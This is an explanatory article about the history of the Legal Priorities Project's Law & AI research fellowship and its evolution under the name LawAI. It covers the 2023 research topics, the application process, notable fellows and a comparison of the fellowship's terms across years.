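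After FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, LPP found legal academics and policymakers less receptive to openly longtermist work. LPP also believed it had already made a good case for protecting future generations in general, and expected to gain less from repeating it.

LPP did not rank these reasons. In its current description of itself, LawAI says that it explored problems from pandemics to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge, and saw a gap in the research. It does not mention FTX there. The 2023 account is better evidence because LPP wrote it during the change and included a reason that concerned longtermism's reputation more than the size of any risk.

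Short AI timelines are an awkward reason to run a fellowship for students, because a law student may need ten years to reach a position of influence, and LPP thought much could be settled by then. LPP cut back on research meant mainly to interest academics in its field, such as surveys of law professors, but kept the fellowships. Keeping them makes sense for fellows who can produce useful research within weeks or take a relevant job soon, but less sense for beginners.

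### What LPP wanted fellows to study

The Legal Priorities Project's call for applications, *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), listed nine possible topics, including strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under negligence law, someone who sues over an injury must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts drop this requirement for activities such as blasting with explosives, so whoever sets off the explosion pays for the damage even if they were careful. A fellow could ask whether the same rule should apply to companies that build or release transformative AI. The rule is attractive because nobody knows yet what reasonable care looks like for such systems. A developer that followed common industry practice might owe nothing under negligence, but strict liability would give it a reason to look for dangers that others had missed.

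Liability is hard to apply to the worst disasters, which would leave nobody to sue or would cost far more than any company could pay. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises a way round this suggested by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI. Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Punitive damages go beyond the claimant's own loss, so a court hearing a smaller case could make the developer pay for the larger catastrophe it had risked. But the court would have to estimate how likely that catastrophe had been.

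Liability also illustrates the "Most Important Case Hypothesis", an idea that LPP wanted to try out in 2023. The hypothesis is that a law's effect on society may depend mostly on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, and much less on how well it works on average. By this standard, a liability rule could compensate thousands of people for ordinary accidents and still fail if it did nothing to prevent the one accident that mattered most.

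Another topic was the major questions doctrine, under which the US Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress when a federal agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. An agency that tried to license advanced AI under a vague statute from decades ago could therefore lose in court. Officials who worry about AI face a further difficulty, because stressing the technology's importance makes their rules look more like a major question. Fellows could help by working out which powers agencies already have and which of them would survive a challenge.

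Other topics included free-speech objections to AI regulation and the design of an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or CERN, the European physics laboratory. LPP also wanted someone to write a syllabus for a university course. The list was only a guide, and in exceptional cases LPP would consider a project on existential risk from a source other than AI.

### Applying in 2023

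The fellowship was remote. It paid $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of full-time work between July and October, and applicants could live in any country. They did not need experience with AI, but LPP did expect them to have thought about catastrophe. In up to 750 characters each, they had to explain:

- how familiar they were with the debate about existential risk from AI
- what motivated them to study how law could reduce that risk
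- which topics they wanted to work on
- which careers they were considering, and how the fellowship would help

Someone who thought the danger was exaggerated would have struggled to answer the second question. LPP had planned to take people already familiar with longtermism, but the call did not mention longtermism.

The deadline was 6 July. One reader had a friend at law school who said that students at good schools make their summer plans well before late June, so most could not commit to full-time work between July and October. The reader worried that LPP was wasting a lot of money by advertising so late, and pointed out that it had also announced its 2022 writing competition in June with a July deadline.

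LPP agreed with the criticism. It knew the American timetable but went ahead anyway, because the funder had promised money only if LPP found suitable applicants. If nobody suitable applied, LPP would have lost only the time spent advertising. If the summer went well, it could ask for money earlier the next time. It had also opened the fellowship to people outside American law schools, and 864 people had applied, 122 of them from the United States.

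LPP received almost six times as many applicants as in 2021, so it was clearly right that it could fill the places. But the numbers don't resolve the objection about quality. Only one applicant in seven came from the United States, just as LPP was turning towards American law, and LPP did not say how many of the 122 were the kind of student the reader had in mind. LPP also didn't count the applicants' time. Hundreds of people wrote answers for the fellowship, and LPP did not mention in the call that its funding was still conditional.

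Longterm Wiki's grant record, *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship*, dates Open Philanthropy's $75,000 grant for the fellowship to August 2023. This fits LPP's account of a funder who waited to see the applicants, although LPP did not name that funder. The grant would cover at most seven full stipends, but the number of fellows can't be worked out from this, because LPP may have had other money or spent some of the grant on staff. If LPP kept to its plan of five to ten fellows, it accepted between one applicant in 173 and one in 86.

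### Two of the fellows

LPP seems not to have published a list of the 2023 fellows, of whom Kevin Frazier is the best documented. LawAI's *Kevin Frazier* credits him with developing the first open-source syllabus on law and AI during his fellowship, and a syllabus was among LPP's topics for 2023. The Org's *Kevin Frazier*, a business directory entry, describes him as a summer research fellow at LPP. In his September 2023 CV, Frazier (2023) said he began working with LPP that summer, but called himself a research affiliate.

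Frazier, who was not a student, had just clerked for the chief justice of Montana, and in August he started a tenure-track job at St. Thomas University in Florida. On 19 June, more than two weeks before applications closed, he had also worked with LPP on a comment to the US Office of Management and Budget about how agencies analyse the effects of regulation.

His course, Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, fills a 16-week semester, and other teachers can shorten, change and republish it. Students earn most of their marks for a project in which they choose a risk from AI, write a memo to a particular official about how to reduce it, and give a ten-minute pitch for the idea. They also write short analyses of particular threats, identifying what makes each threat more likely, who could change that, what those people could do, what the law allows, and how to get them to act.

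This is very close to LPP's own research plan in 2023, which was to identify possible actions by key actors, evaluate them, and then establish which ones the law allowed or required. Frazier thanked LPP for "encouraging and informing" the syllabus, so this is a more convincing case of LPP's influence than a project that a fellow had brought to the programme.

It is less clear how widely professors have used the course. Frazier hoped to encourage widespread teaching and planned a mailing list for professors, but he had not formally launched the list when he wrote the introduction. LawAI gives no count of courses based on the syllabus. In a later CV, Frazier (2024) listed the first law and AI course at St. Thomas among his teaching duties.

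Frazier now directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas and has testified before Congress three times, according to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*. He also wrote a LawAI paper with Cullen O'Keefe on how progress in AI can make it cheaper to regulate AI. LPP could help scholars enter the field but had no say over what they later concluded, and Frazier's emphasis has shifted. In the syllabus he wanted to train "AI emergency planners", while his university now describes his subject as regulation that accelerates the adoption of AI. These aims are compatible, and he has also proposed voluntary checks on powerful models before companies release them.

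Matteo Pistillo was probably a 2023 fellow too. LawAI's *Matteo Pistillo* gives no year, but he was a summer fellow before becoming a research scholar. He had left for Apollo Research by September 2024, according to The Org's *Matteo Pistillo*. He came to the fellowship after five years at a large law firm and a master's degree at Stanford. At LawAI he wrote a paper with Christoph Winter and two others on compute thresholds, which are amounts of computing power above which a developer has extra legal duties. He also studied insurance against AI risks and, during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, earlier codes of practice.

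Pistillo now works on governance at Apollo Research, which advises governments on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. He researches this risk and companies' internal use of their own AI systems, according to Lawfare's *Matteo Pistillo*. Few fellows' later jobs match LPP's original purpose as closely.

### From LPP to LawAI

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) changed its name soon after the 2023 fellowship. It was still posting under its old name around a conference in Boston in late 2023. In its call for the next summer's fellows, LawAI (2024) called itself "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". An audio version of that call, The Nonlinear Library's *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship* (2024), gives the call's date as 8 February 2024, so the name changed in the few months between.

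The 2024 fellowship was again remote and paid $10,000, but the deadline was in February, which addressed the complaint about American students. LawAI asked for people who wanted to address "risks from transformative AI" and no longer mentioned existential risk. When a reader asked whether it would publish a collection of the fellows' work, LawAI replied that it had no specific plans, since some fellows might write internal papers or private pieces for particular actors. Published work therefore doesn't show everything later fellows did.

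For the 2025 fellowship on US law, LawAI moved the deadline to January, paid fellows $1,500 a week and brought them all to Washington for a week. It then added a *Winter Research Fellowship*, which ran from January to April 2026 and divided fellows between US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers, its team for more exploratory research.

### The fellowship now

LawAI has kept these three tracks (US, EU Law and Legal Frontiers) for summer 2027, with applications due on 29 January. The table compares the terms in its calls for applications with those of the 2023 fellowship.

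| | 2023 | US, 2027 | EU Law, 2027 | Legal Frontiers, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8–12 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Place | Remote | Washington, DC | Cambridge, UK | Mainly remote |
| Pay | $10,000 in total | $2,000 a week | £1,000 a week | $1,800 a week in the US, £1,000 in the EU or UK |
| Payment for relocating | None | $10,000 | £7,000 | Possible in some cases |
| Week together | None | Washington, DC | Cambridge, UK | Washington, DC |

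A fellow who moves to Washington will receive $30,000 in total, three times the 2023 stipend. The higher pay makes the summer more realistic for a lawyer with a job and a mortgage, and LawAI now invites practising lawyers and law professors as well as students. Inviting them also makes sense if advanced AI will arrive soon, because they can use what they learn immediately, though LawAI doesn't give this as its reason.

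In 2023 fellows could take part from anywhere. LawAI now strongly encourages fellows on the US and EU tracks to attend in person, which may require a visa, and when selecting law students for the US track it considers whether they can. Applicants to the US track must also understand American law through study or comparable work. Legal Frontiers is mostly for people who know US, EU or UK law. A Kenyan law graduate without that background would do best to try the EU track, where experience of EU law is desirable but not required.

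Legal Frontiers also accepts people from outside law. One recent fellow, MaryAnne Rodrigues, has degrees in AI ethics and in philosophy and psychology. According to LawAI's *MaryAnne Rodrigues*, her work focuses on model specs and AI constitutions, in which companies set out how their models should behave. On the US side, LawAI's *Corin Katzke* describes a Harvard law student who previously worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. As at the Oxford institute, at least some places still go to people who already know the subject.

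LawAI offers $1,000 to people who refer a successful candidate. LPP had 864 applicants in 2023, so the payment is presumably meant to find better-suited applicants rather than just more of them. In 2026 LawAI advertised a separate fellowship for scholars who want to become law professors in the United States. HeySuccess' *Law & AI Academic Fellowship* describes it as an alternative to junior posts at universities.

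The core of the summer fellowship has changed little. Each fellow still works on a project with a mentor, gets help with career planning, and can write anything from a short report to a law review article. The choice of topic is now more flexible than under LPP's idea of giving fellows a list. US fellows settle on a topic with their mentor, and the EU team's priorities shape the choice on the EU track. All three tracks welcome other suggestions that fit LawAI's research.

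The fellowship has dropped pandemics, climate change and the other causes, along with the longtermist language. LawAI describes its mission as promoting safety, security and the rule of law. In a recorded interview, it asks applicants for their perspective on AI development and its implications for society, law and policy. An applicant who cares mainly about fair enforcement of the AI Act can now answer as sincerely as one who fears human extinction. This probably gives LawAI a broader choice of lawyers, but it also makes it harder to know how many of them share the concern that led LPP to start the fellowship.

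LawAI says that former fellows have gone on to the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, leading AI companies, universities and think tanks, including LawAI itself. On its general page about the organisation, it refers to "senior roles". These claims cover all years together, and LawAI gives no names or numbers. Many recent fellows were already lawyers or academics when they arrived, so some would probably have reached such jobs without the fellowship.
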